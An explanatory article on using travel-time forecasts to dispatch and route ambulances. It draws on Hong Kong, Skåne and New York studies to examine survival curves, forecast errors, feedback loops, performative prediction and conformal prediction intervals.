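# Automated predictions in safety-critical decisions: the ethics of routing emergency vehicles by traffic forecast

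## What these systems decide and what a minute costs

Emergency services use software to help choose which ambulance goes to a call (*dispatch*) and which roads it takes (*routing*). Both run through computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the control-room software that records calls, locates vehicles and proposes or makes assignments. Both increasingly rely on travel-time forecasts, which predict how long a given vehicle will take to reach a given address. The older method divides a city into fixed districts and assigns each address to one depot regardless of traffic. With a forecast, the control room can send the ambulance expected to arrive first, but if the forecast is wrong, it may send a slower one.

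### One call, from the telephone to the patient

Hong Kong is a good example because its auditors, legislators and researchers have all written about its ambulances. The police answer 999 calls and pass requests for an ambulance to the Fire Services Department, which runs the service. The Standard's *Next-generation 999 system to support photos and multimedia reporting* reports that the police took 7.4 seconds on average to answer in 2025. Calls can be delayed at this stage, before any forecast is used. After the Wang Fuk Court fire, the city's security chief, Chris Tang, told legislators that the police had about 200 telephone lines and the fire services about 30, so callers waited while the police tried to get through. The two departments were still sending each other faxes, according to The Standard's *Call handling ‘not ideal’ in Wang Fuk Court fire*.

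A call-taker at the fire services then confirms the address, what has happened and the patient's condition, and enters these into the mobilising system, Hong Kong's version of CAD. Landline callers are easy to locate, but someone calling from a mobile phone on a hillside is harder to find. In its 2017 review, the Hong Kong Fire Services Department listed locating mobile callers as a feature of its next system. The department later scheduled that system for the second quarter of 2025, in *To move with the times*. In April 2026, Tang said a new command system, presumably the same one, was planned for early 2027.

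In Hong Kong, one member of staff sends the ambulance while another gives the caller computer-guided advice on what to do until it arrives. The city has used this arrangement since October 2018 and keeps the two jobs separate so that the advice does not delay the ambulance, according to a government notice, *New emergency service introduced* (2018).

Prediction has started to reach this early stage too. *AI in Public Safety* (2023), from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes software from the company Corti that listens to calls for signs of cardiac arrest and prompts the call-taker. Several agencies have begun to detect road crashes from drivers' reports on apps such as Waze, according to Mukhopadhyay's tutorial *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023). In Hong Kong, Tang rejected a proposal in April 2026 to filter duplicate 999 calls by software, saying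 that such calls need professional judgment. By October, he had announced live video and AI triage of calls for 2028, as 陳嘉明 (2026) reported in *999服務升級 2028年啟用視像報案及AI分流*.

The next decision is which vehicle to send. Hong Kong sends the ambulance that can arrive soonest. But the nearest ambulance may be the only one covering its neighbourhood, and Mukhopadhyay points out that always sending the closest unit does not necessarily keep response times lowest in the long run. First responders told him and his colleagues that ethical and legal constraints could still require it for critical calls. The rule therefore favours the current patient over people who call later, and it did so before anyone automated it.

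The crew then needs a route. Hong Kong's fire-service staff can switch on a "green wave", a run of green lights along a chosen road, as Chim (2021) of the Transport Department explained in *Traffic control for emergency vehicles*. When the ambulance arrives, the patient may still be thirty floors up. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026), a study of Hong Kong, therefore splits response time into three parts: activation (taking the call and getting the crew moving), travel, and vertical access (getting from the street door to the patient).

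The city's official target doesn't include the time the crew takes to reach the patient after the ambulance stops. It allows twelve minutes, which the Audit Commission breaks down into two for activation and ten for travel to the scene. An ambulance can therefore meet the target even if its crew takes several more minutes to reach the patient. A travel-time forecast also omits this delay before treatment, since it predicts only when the vehicle will stop.

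Dispatch by forecast does not guarantee faster arrivals overall, either. Hong Kong's current mobilising system came into use in June 2005 and let ambulances cross district lines. The share of emergency calls that an ambulance reached within the ten minutes fell from 91.2% in 2004 to 87.4% in the first half of 2008. Demand had been growing steeply for years, so the fall does not show that the software was at fault. The auditors asked the department to find out why it happened.

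### How much the software decides

Dispatch software can use a traffic forecast in three ways, each leaving the dispatcher less control. It can show predicted times to the dispatcher, who chooses a vehicle. It can select a vehicle that goes unless the dispatcher overrides the choice. Or it can assign the vehicle itself.

These arrangements are very different on paper, but they may differ less on a night shift because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. EENA holds that humans should always make the final decision on dispatch, but a default that nobody ever overrides would still formally satisfy that principle.

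The published descriptions of Hong Kong's ambulance dispatch fit either a default or an assignment, and it is uncomfortable that an outsider cannot tell which is used in a city of millions. The Audit Commission's *Emergency ambulance service* (2008) states that the mobilising system "will assign" the ambulance that can reach the scene in the shortest time. This suggests full assignment, but the audit's description of the system does not mention whether an operator can step in. The audit is also eighteen years old, and Lin and colleagues rely on it when they describe Hong Kong as dispatching by shortest predicted time. Elsewhere in their paper, they write of dispatchers who "often choose" between two nearby depots, which suggests that a person still has some say.

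Delhi's system, which the traffic police were rolling out in June 2026, recommends routes but does not choose which vehicle to send. Rediff reported that it will combine live camera footage with AI-based congestion analysis and alert ambulances and fire engines to the fastest route. The police started the work after several emergencies, including a hotel fire that killed 22 people, after which some residents alleged that traffic had delayed the fire engines. Officers spoke of "recommendations" and "advisories", so this appears to be the mildest degree of automation, in which the system only displays a forecast, though it does so to crews on the road as well as control-room staff. Rediff gave no accuracy figure and did not report who may depart from the recommended route or what happens to a driver who does.

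United Hatzalah, a volunteer emergency medical organisation in Israel, uses prediction before anyone calls for help. Its command centre in Jerusalem forecasts where emergencies will occur in the next 10 to 30 minutes and positions 20 new ambulances to match, according to i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*. Volunteers see the forecast in an app and can move towards the expected spot, so for them it is advice. i24NEWS does not make clear whether the software or a manager positions the ambulances.

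Dov Maisel, the organisation's vice president of operations, says the system is about 90 percent accurate. This self-reported figure means little without a definition of a correct forecast. A forecast that someone will need an ambulance within half an hour will nearly always come true for a large, busy district but rarely for a single street.

The case for giving software more authority rests on speed and on small gains across many calls. EENA describes a study of the Dutch region Brabant Zuid-Oost in which researchers trained a system on dispatchers' decision tree and past decisions. The system decided much faster than people did, and on-time responses to highly urgent requests rose by 0.77 per cent, which the researchers equated with more than seven extra ambulance shifts a week.

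### What a minute costs

The usual evidence that minutes matter comes from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient needs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and often an electric shock. Lin and colleagues give survival as about 49% with immediate resuscitation and about 22% after a four-minute delay. They took the figures from a model by Waalewijn and colleagues (2001), in *Survival models for out-of-hospital cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, who studied witnessed, non-traumatic resuscitations in and around Amsterdam. A short formula reproduces both numbers:

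s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.04 + 0.3t))

Here s is the probability that the patient leaves hospital alive. It is tempting to read t as the ambulance's response time, but t is the number of minutes from collapse to the first CPR, whoever gives it. This is clear from the fuller version that Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007) reproduce in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(0.04 + 0.7w + 0.3c + 0.14(r − c)))

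In this version c is the time from collapse to CPR, r is the response time, and w is 1 if ambulance staff witnessed the collapse and 0 otherwise. The short curve follows only if no ambulance staff are present, somebody calls at the moment of collapse, and no bystander starts CPR before the crew arrives. Then r equals c and the last term is zero.

The distinction changes how much a late ambulance reduces the chance of survival. Suppose the crew arrives after ten minutes. With no CPR until then, the formula gives a chance of just under 5%. If the wife in the example starts CPR after one minute, it gives about 17%. The ambulance still matters to her husband, perhaps more than before. A delay from nine minutes to ten now lowers his chance by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without CPR, because his chance is higher to begin with.

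The curve also falls steeply at first and more gradually later. Without a bystander, the first minute of delay lowers survival by about 7 percentage points, and the twelfth lowers it by less than 1. The effect of a sixty-second error in a travel-time forecast therefore depends on how long the delay already is.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Erkut and colleagues compare four such models, whose estimates differ a good deal. The table applies each formula under the paper's simplifying assumptions: an immediate call, no bystander CPR, CPR on arrival and, where the model requires them, a shock one minute later and advanced care sixteen minutes after arrival.

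| Origin of the data | Crew arrives at once | After 4 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, Washington | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| Tucson and King County | 53% | 30% | 9% |
| Amsterdam region | 49% | 22% | 5% |
| Ontario | 34% | 15% | 4% |

The first two models cover only patients with a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. The zero for King County comes from fitting a straight line, and between 3% and 20% of patients lived where that model predicted no survivors. Still, in all four models, predicted survival falls by between two-fifths and two-thirds in the first four minutes. Survival also fell with delay in a casino study, where 74% of patients who received a shock within three minutes survived, compared with 49% of those who received it later. The study's timings were more accurate than most because security cameras had recorded the moment of collapse.

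All of this evidence is old. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Taipei for the link between response time and outcome, but they take the size of the effect from a 2001 study of Amsterdam. Telephone advice of the kind Hong Kong introduced in 2018 should get CPR started sooner, which would change the estimates. The curves are more reliable for how survival falls with delay than for any patient's chance of surviving today.

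Erkut and colleagues quote one study that found "little evidence" that tightening response-time standards would save lives, unless the standards were brought below five minutes. They attribute this to the standards themselves. A nine-minute target counts an instant arrival and an arrival at nine minutes as equal successes, though survival is about five times higher with the instant arrival. When they used a computer to choose ambulance station sites in Edmonton, Canada, the sites that did best on such a target produced up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than sites chosen to maximise survival. Sites chosen to minimise average distance produced up to 23.5% fewer.

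A few minutes matter little for many calls. From 2004 to 2007, 40.5% of the patients whom Hong Kong's ambulances brought to emergency departments were classed as semi-urgent, non-urgent or unclassified, groups that included sprains, bruises and minor abrasions. The Hospital Authority objected to treating this as misuse, because a patient's condition may worsen before help comes and the hospital assigns the category too late to guide the dispatcher. Consultants to the Fire Services Department estimated that about half of calls were critical, life-threatening or serious, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Emergency ambulance service*. Strokes, breathing difficulties and severe bleeding fall between sprains and cardiac arrest. Erkut and colleagues argue that speed matters for these conditions too, but they found almost no published research on how survival from them changes with response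 time.

Hong Kong has not made these distinctions in its target. In 2005 the department's consultants proposed a nine-minute target for critical calls, according to *Ambulance priority dispatch system proposed* (2005), but in 2018 the pledge was still twelve minutes for emergency calls in general.

When a control room sends the ambulance with the shortest predicted time, an error in that prediction may greatly reduce a patient's chance of survival or may make no difference. One question is whether the control room may rely on the prediction when no one can fully inspect the system's parts, explain its outputs, test its performance and reconstruct what happened on a given night. Another is who must answer for a death when different suppliers provided the map, traffic feed, forecasting model and dispatch software, and a dispatcher accepted the result. A third is how to weigh the harm when sending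 an ambulance to reach one patient sooner leaves another patient waiting for it.

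## From traffic data to a chosen ambulance and route

A travel-time forecast takes several steps, each of which introduces errors, and the emergency service usually controls only the first and last. The service knows where its own ambulances are, but commercial companies supply the traffic speeds, and often the forecast of those speeds and the route as well. Somebody then has to adjust the travel time for a vehicle with a siren, and the CAD software ranks the ambulances by the adjusted times.

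### From moving phones to road speeds

A satellite receiver in each ambulance reports its position to the control room, but the position on the dispatcher's screen is always slightly old. *Accurate AI-Driven Emergency Vehicle Location Tracking in Healthcare ITS Digital Twin* (2025) describes a persistent time lag between the real ambulance and its digital copy, and proposes machine-learning models to correct it. At 60 km/h an ambulance covers 500 metres in thirty seconds, which on a motorway can put it past the exit on its calculated route.

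Choosing an ambulance and route also requires data on how fast other traffic is moving. Phones and vehicles that report their positions as they travel are called probes, and companies such as HERE sell speed data derived from them. *Macroscopic Emission Modeling of Urban Traffic Using Probe Vehicle Data* (2025) uses three months of HERE data for the whole United States, including the road layout, traffic counts, speeds and number of probes, to estimate the speed on each road segment in 15-minute steps. The study was about emissions, and a live navigation feed may update more often, but any such average can't reflect a crash that blocked the road three minutes ago. On a side street at four in the morning, the average may come from a single driver who is moving slowly to look for parking.

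An emergency service can't fill these gaps from its own records. For *A traffic simulation-informed explainable boosting machine model of emergency vehicle speeds*, Namdarpour, Zuo and colleagues (2025) worked with the New York City Fire Department (FDNY), which also runs ambulances. They note that the department has data only on its own vehicles, not on the traffic ahead of them. So they combined signal timings and traffic counts with data from the city's transportation department and the company Airsage, and 15 students helped collect observations in the street. Smart Cities Dive reported plans to add data from cameras, the navigation app Waze, taxis and social media.

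### Forecasting the speeds and finding a path

Current speeds are not enough, because an ambulance that leaves now may reach the far end of its route ten minutes later. A forecasting model therefore takes the recent states of the traffic and predicts the next one:

(Q₍t−W₎, …, Q₍t−1₎) → Q̂₍t₎

Here Q is the traffic on every part of the network at a given time, W is the number of past steps the model uses, and the hat marks a prediction. To predict further ahead, the software can use each prediction, including any errors in it, as input for the next step.

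Many of these models are graph neural networks, which treat the road network as a set of linked points and learn from past data how congestion spreads between them. They do well on the daily commute. In *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks*, Gorczyca, Kucharski and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict travel time when the same drivers leave at the same times but take different roads, using a simulation of 1,034 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt. Their model, which received the planned routes as an input, predicted the drivers' total travel time with an error of 10.3%, compared with errors of 18% to 82% for the conventional models.

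The comparison was uneven because the conventional models could not use the route information, and the traffic was only simulated. But a similar problem occurs in real cities when a flood or road closure makes drivers change routes, because a model trained on ordinary days still predicts the usual traffic. Demand for ambulances may also peak at these times.

Routing software then adds up the time along each possible path and chooses the smallest total:

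T = d₁/v₁ + d₂/v₂ + … + dₙ/vₙ

Each d is the length of a road segment and each v is its forecast speed. Standard algorithms find the smallest total quickly and exactly, so this is probably the most reliable step in the chain. Most errors here come from what the sum leaves out, such as junctions. *Intersection-Aware Assessment of EMS Accessibility in NYC* (2024) reports that an earlier model of ambulance access in New York underestimated travel times, and proposes a model that accounts for the number of intersections along the route.

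The size of the vehicle matters too. NIST's *A Responder's Critical Path*, an article from the US standards agency, explains that fire engines can't use some narrow or winding roads that suit a car, and that left turns raise their risk of a crash. Flash floods have washed emergency vehicles away and killed their crews. Researchers at Southern Methodist University worked with the Dallas fire service to build SAFE-NET, a routing platform that adds ten years of crash data and a flood model to the usual travel times. A safe route may take longer than the fastest one, so choosing what to minimise is a judgment about risk to the crew and other people on the road.

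Commercial navigation services can recommend different routes for the same trip. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) compares routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom in Florence, Milan and Rome. The routes overlapped by 76.4% on average, but by only 13% for one trip across Milan. The paper also lists what each service claims to optimise. TomTom's "fastest" setting looks for the shortest travel time "while keeping the routes sensible", while the entry for Google Maps is "not available".

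### What a siren changes

Everything so far describes an ordinary car, but an ambulance with its siren on can pass red lights and drive around queues, though it depends on other drivers noticing and moving aside. The simplest adjustment is to shorten every predicted travel time by the same percentage. Swedish specialists in stroke transport assumed that ambulances complete trips 5% faster than cars. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption against ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, a region in southern Sweden.

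The researchers requested a Google estimate for each combination of origin, destination, weekday and hour, and subtracted 5% to apply the rule. They also trained a neural network on the ambulance records, using facts that a dispatcher has at the start: the origin area, destination area, priority, weekday and hour. The first three columns of figures give the average size of the error, in minutes, on trips kept out of training.

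| Priority | Google Maps | Google less 5% | Model trained on ambulance trips | Real time as a share of Google's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (emergency) | 26.8 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 54% |
| 2 (urgent) | 19.5 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 3 (routine) | 10.1 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 87% |

Google's error is largest for the patients it could harm most, and it is almost entirely overestimation. Emergency trips took 29.3 minutes on average, so a 54% ratio of actual to predicted time implies that Google's average prediction was about 54 minutes. That is 25 minutes too long, which accounts for nearly all of the 26.8-minute error.

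An error this regular should be easy to reduce. A control room could multiply Google's estimate by 0.54 for emergencies, 0.70 for urgent trips and 0.87 for routine ones. Abid and colleagues show that applying the same discount to every trip fails, but they don't report how well three separate discounts would work. That omission is unfortunate because three discounts would be the simplest remaining alternative to their model.

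The size of the gap is also uncertain. Google's service gives no estimates for past dates, so the researchers matched each trip to the same weekday and hour on a later date. The original trips took place during the pandemic, when the roads may have been emptier. The researchers also knew locations only by area, so Google's routes did not run from door to door.

The routine trips give a rough idea of how much this matters. Crews presumably drove them without sirens, so the trips should have taken about as long as they would by car, but they took 87% of Google's time. If whatever caused this 13% gap affected emergency trips equally, sirens would cut the journey to about 62% of a car's time rather than 54%, which is still far from the 5% rule.

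A bigger problem with using these results for emergency dispatch is that most of the trips were not emergencies. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same region and years, counts 2,345 emergency trips among 20,738. Over three-quarters of all trips followed routes that appear more than 500 times in the two years of records. This repetition suggests transfers between hospitals and clinics, though busy pairs of districts could account for some of it.

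The neural network has mostly learned how long ambulances take between particular places, and it uses no traffic feed. When the researchers shuffled the origins at random, its average error rose by 14.6 minutes, and shuffling the destinations added 14.4. Shuffling the priority added 1.2 minutes, the hour 0.4 and the weekday 0.1. The network beat Google on familiar routes, but a patient may live on a street that no ambulance in the records visited. The comparison also didn't test live traffic data, since Google had to estimate the traffic for a future date.

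### Errors in the ambulance's own records

Training on ambulance records removes the need to guess at the effect of a siren, but the records have faults. Staff may log a departure or an arrival too early or too late, and satellite positions can be wrong. A hospital and a clinic on the same campus may share one set of coordinates, so a trip between them appears to cover no distance.

In the companion paper, Abid and colleagues measured how much such faults matter by training the same kind of neural network three times. The first version used all 22,360 trips, the second left out trips between places with identical coordinates, and the third also left out trips with an average speed below 5 km/h or above 150 km/h. The cleaning removed 7.3% of the records and raised R², the share of the variation in travel times that the model accounts for, from 0.62 to 0.65 and then to 0.74. The average error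 fell less sharply, from 4.83 minutes to 4.42, because R² depends on squared errors and a few very bad records can lower it considerably.

A dispatcher wouldn't get the full improvement. The researchers cleaned the data before setting aside the test trips, so the cleaning made the test easier as well as the training. The speed rule also depends on how long the trip took, which nobody knows when the call comes in.

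If a flooded underpass makes an ambulance take an hour to cover four kilometres, its average speed is 4 km/h, and the rule deletes the trip as a likely recording error. Many of the deleted trips probably were errors, such as waiting time logged as driving. But speed alone can't distinguish these errors from real delays, which are what a control room most needs to know about.

In *Beyond Distance and Speed Limit*, Norén, Larsson and colleagues (2026) used satellite tracks from emergency vehicles across Sweden and built an automatic check to remove flawed ones. They then tested whether accounting for speed bumps, rain and vehicle size improved a forecast based only on speed limits. One of the best models was a compact decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and more complex models added little. The tree lowered the average percentage error by 5.61 points and the root mean squared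 error, which gives large misses extra weight, by about 20 seconds.

### Simulated ambulances in Harlem

Work in New York suggests that ambulance services should not ignore ordinary traffic estimates, even though these are far off for ambulances. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, has developed a model called EMVAID with the city's fire department. The department's average response time to medical emergencies rose from about 10.4 minutes in 2015 to nearly 13.7 in 2023. In the slightly earlier figures that Namdarpour and colleagues cite, travel time accounts for more than half of the increase.

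Since nobody had records of the traffic around each ambulance, the team simulated it. They used traffic data and GPS tracks from nearly 1,000 ambulance responses in 2023 to build a "digital twin" of West Harlem and Morningside Heights, a detailed computer model of the streets and the vehicles on them. The project description, C2SMARTER's *An AI-reinforced Traffic Digital Twin for Testing Emergency Vehicle Interventions*, explains that the model had to reproduce the conditions at particular incidents, including how drivers react to a siren, whereas most traffic simulations reproduce a typical hour.

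The researchers then trained EMVAID on the ambulance speeds from the simulation. It predicts the speed on each street segment by adding up separate contributions:

speed = constant + f₁(traffic speed) + f₂(congestion) + f₃(number of lanes) + …

The full model, an explainable boosting machine, also has terms for some pairs of factors. The team chose this method over less transparent ones of similar accuracy because a planner can plot each f as a curve and see how much it adds to a prediction.

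The speed of the surrounding traffic was the strongest predictor of the ambulance's speed, followed by congestion. Ambulances generally moved faster on two-lane streets than on one-lane streets, but lanes beyond the second made little difference. They were also slightly faster on streets with unprotected bike lanes, perhaps because these leave room to pass stopped cars.

This is compatible with Google's poor estimates in Skåne, because an estimate can be far too high and still rise and fall with the true value. Ordinary traffic is therefore a useful input to an ambulance forecast, even though a car's travel time is a bad substitute for one. The New York evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the training speeds came from a simulator, so the link between traffic and ambulance speed partly reflects how the researchers programmed simulated drivers to make way.

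Namdarpour and colleagues put the model's typical error at about 5 miles per hour on each segment. An ambulance takes four minutes to cover a mile at an average of 15 mph, six minutes at 10 mph and three at 20 mph. Over a whole route some of these errors cancel out, but not if traffic across the neighbourhood is slower than the forecast.

In simulation, the researchers cut expected travel time by 14.5%, the project's main result, by changing the street corners where ambulances wait between calls, not by finding better routes. Neighbourhood ambulances handled 55% of calls, up from 41%. The result held when the researchers deliberately added errors to EMVAID's predictions, but they present it as a demonstration and consider the figure optimistic because real ambulances are often busy or returning from a hospital.

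Dispatch tolerates errors less well than the choice of where ambulances wait. A good waiting place has to suit hundreds of calls, over which errors in both directions tend to balance. The control room chooses an ambulance only once for each patient, so there are no other choices to offset an error.

### When an error sends the wrong ambulance

In the last step, the CAD software sorts the available ambulances by predicted time, so the choice depends on their order. Suppose Google predicts 20 minutes for ambulance A and 24 for ambulance B, but both take only 54% of that. A would arrive after 10.8 minutes and B after 13.0. Google's estimates would be wrong by about 9 and 11 minutes, but the control room would still send the ambulance that would arrive first.

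Now suppose that A's route follows a narrow street where cars have no room to pull over, so A takes 75% of Google's time. A arrives after 15.0 minutes, but B would have taken 13.0. The *regret*, meaning how much later help arrived than under the best option available, is two minutes. Yet Google's estimate for A is more accurate than before, because it is off by only 5 minutes.

More generally, if r is the real time as a share of the estimate, A is the right choice as long as

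20 × r(A) < 24 × r(B)

This means that A's ratio can exceed B's by up to 20% before the order changes. An error on a single route can change which ambulance is sent, but an error that affects every ambulance in the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, however large it is. A flat discount such as the 5% rule therefore can't correct the order, because it multiplies both predicted times by the same number. It does affect other decisions, such as what to tell the caller or whether to ask a neighbouring service for help.

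Small errors can change which ambulance is chosen when the predicted arrival times are close. The Skåne model's average error for emergencies is 5.6 minutes, more than twice the gap between A and B in the first case. Some of that error may affect both vehicles equally, for instance if the patient's street is hard to reach from any direction, which wouldn't change their ranking. A control room therefore can't work out from the average alone how often its software would choose the wrong ambulance.

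Ranking ambulances by forecast arrival time also tends to select forecasts that are too optimistic. Suppose two ambulances are each ten minutes away, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12 minutes. Neither forecast is biased, but the control room picks the lower one, which is 8 in three cases out of four and averages 9. The crew therefore arrives a minute later than forecast, on average.

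### Forecasts that change their own data

After ambulance A arrives in fifteen minutes, the control room has a record of its trip but no record that B would have taken thirteen, because B never went. Dispatch records contain only the chosen trips, so once software makes or guides the choice, its past forecasts help determine the data it learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop.

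Retraining on recorded arrival times corrects travel forecasts that are too short but can leave those that are too long uncorrected. If the forecast underestimates ambulance B's travel time by five minutes, the control room sends B, it arrives late, and the late arrival goes into the next round of training. If the forecast is five minutes too long, the control room sends another ambulance, so there is no arrival time for B to correct the error, which can last for years.

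A service could learn more by sometimes sending the vehicle that ranks second, but it would knowingly risk a slower response for the patient. A less drastic option is to predict speeds for each road segment, as EMVAID does, so that trips to other addresses provide evidence about the same roads. Drives without a siren are less useful as evidence, given how much the ratios in Skåne differed by priority.

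Traffic forecasts affect their own data more directly, because drivers act on them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict, and they name traffic as an example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes people leaving a concert who all see the same fastest route on their phones, which stops being the fastest if enough of them take it.

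Some simple numbers show what this does to a forecast. Say that when an app displays 10 minutes for a road, it attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 20. When the app displays 20, drivers stay away and the trip takes 10. If the response in between follows a straight line, the real time for a displayed time y is

R(y) = 30 − y

A displayed time of 15 minutes is the only one that comes true. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the general result to economists of the 1950s. If outcomes stay within a fixed range and people's response has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes, there is always at least one forecast that will come true after publication.

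Finding that forecast is harder. If the company replaces each forecast with the last observed time, the app alternates between 10 and 20 forever. With a weaker response, such as R(y) = 22.5 − 0.5y, the same method produces forecasts of 10, 17.5, 13.75 and 15.6, which approach 15.

Perdomo and colleagues work this out for prediction models in general. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss, ℓ, on those data:

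PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining means choosing new settings to fit the data that the old settings produced. Repeated retraining provably settles down if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the settings change, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss function curves, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

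A model that has settled may still not be good, because it fits data that it helped to create. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since a better model may exist but those data would not show it.

How strongly drivers respond to a prediction has to be measured. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) represents it by the fraction m/n, where n is the number of drivers in a sample and m is the number who changed their route because of the prediction. The company that runs the app can observe this fraction, but an emergency service that buys the forecast usually can't.

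One ambulance hardly affects traffic, but it may rely on a forecast that also guides thousands of drivers. In their simulations of the three Italian cities, Cornacchia and colleagues raised the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100%. When all drivers followed it, they used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did. Traffic shifted towards motorways and main roads. These make up about 6% of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%.

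More concentrated traffic is not always slower. When all drivers followed Google's or TomTom's routes in Milan, emissions fell by 19–22%, whereas in Rome some services increased them. Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, found a 6.5% reduction in average travel time. Navigation advice could therefore help an ambulance even when it puts more cars on its route. Whether it does depends on the city, how many drivers follow the app, and whether cars on the busier main roads have room to move aside.

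## How uncertain a single travel-time forecast is

Lin and colleagues simulated an emergency at 18:29 on 30 January 2025 in Mid-Levels, a residential area on Hong Kong Island. Google predicted that an ambulance would take 712 seconds from the Morrison Hill depot and 802 from Mount Davis, so a control room following the forecast would choose Morrison Hill. In the simulation, the ambulance from Morrison Hill took 932 seconds and the one from Mount Davis took 792, so following the forecast would have added 140 seconds to the response.

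The Mount Davis forecast was off by only ten seconds, and the Morrison Hill forecast by 220. Both were *point estimates*, single numbers with no statement of their uncertainty, so the control room could not tell from them that one was much less reliable than the other. The extra time appeared only after the ambulance had left.

Dispatch research often uses a single estimate for each travel time too. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) describes a system trained to choose which ambulance to send and where ambulances should wait. It reports cuts of up to 30% in mean response time on San Francisco's emergency calls. The model uses one driving time for each pair of places.

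Google can also supply an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. For the Mid-Levels call, these were 668 and 1,379 seconds from Morrison Hill, and 646 and 1,233 seconds from Mount Davis. Both simulated times fell inside their ranges, but the ranges were too wide and too similar to help a dispatcher choose between the depots. Across 50 locations in the area, the two depots' ranges overlapped in about 99.5% of simulations. The overlap averaged 377 seconds, compared with an average trip of 596 seconds. Lin and colleagues give no figure for how often the true time should fall inside such a range, so a dispatcher can't tell how far to trust it.

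### Turning past errors into a range

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true travel time in a stated share of cases, such as 90%. Abid and colleagues give an example in which the interval could change a decision. Ambulance A is expected to arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and ambulance B in 11 minutes, give or take 1.

If these are 90% intervals and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, A arrives before B about 63% of the time. But A arrives within twelve minutes only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for B. A control room that wants whichever is more likely to arrive first would send A, while one with a twelve-minute limit would send B, even though the point estimates favour A.

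Abid and colleagues calculate their intervals for ambulance trips in Skåne with *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to work out how wide the interval should be. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Hold back some past trips. The researchers trained their model on 70% of the records, held back 15% (about 3,110 trips) for this purpose, and kept the last 15% for a final test.
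2. Forecast each held-back trip and record the size of the error, r = |actual time − forecast|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of held-back trips and α is the share of misses the service will accept. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, which in Skåne points to roughly the 2,800th error. It was 8.8 minutes.
4. Add this margin to each new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 36 minutes becomes a range from 27.2 to 44.8.

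The "+ 1" in the third step counts the new trip. If there are nine held-back trips and the new trip resembles them, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. A margin equal to the largest of the nine past errors therefore covers the new trip at least 90% of the time. With only eight past trips, the formula requires a ninth error, which doesn't exist, so the method can't guarantee 90% coverage.

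The general guarantee is

P(actual time lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

It holds for any forecasting model, though a bad model will have a wide interval. Abid and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds per trip on a laptop to compute both the forecast and the interval, so computing time doesn't justify showing a dispatcher the forecast alone.

In the Skåne test, the margin of 8.8 minutes either side of the forecast covered 89.1% of trips. A conventional method that assumes bell-shaped errors covered 93.2%, but its intervals averaged 24.7 minutes wide, compared with 17.6 minutes for the first method. Even the narrower interval is wide for dispatch, because an emergency trip forecast at 30 minutes has a range of about 21 to 39 minutes, and the competing ambulance may be only a minute or two further away.

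A better model with the same inputs could not remove most of this uncertainty. The researchers grouped trips by route and hour of day, and in the 234 groups with at least 20 trips, travel times typically had a standard deviation of about 7 minutes. Traffic, weather and the incident itself presumably account for some of this variation, but the model had no information about them.

The guarantee also applies to one forecast at a time, whereas a control room picks the shortest of several, which favours forecasts that are too short. Suppose two ambulances are equally far away and their forecast errors are independent. Each forecast has a 5% chance of being too short by more than the margin and the same chance of being too long. The interval for the ambulance with the shorter forecast still covers 90% of trips, but that ambulance arrives after the end of the interval in 9.75% of cases and before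 the start in only 0.25%.

### When new trips stop resembling old ones

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new trip must be as likely as any past trip to have the largest error, the smallest, or any in between. When a flood closes an underpass for the first time, the next trip through that district will probably have one of the largest errors on record. The software would still print an interval labelled 90%, but the chance that the trip's actual time falls within it would be lower than that. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for rare or unprecedented events such as major road closures.

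Some changes are easier to correct for. If a depot closes, a larger share of trips will be long, but a trip of a given length will take about as long as before. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a remedy for this situation, weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past errors from kinds of trip that have become more common and less to errors from kinds that have become rarer. The service has to estimate those weights. Weighting doesn't help in a flood, because the same trip now takes longer and errors from dry days don't show how much longer.

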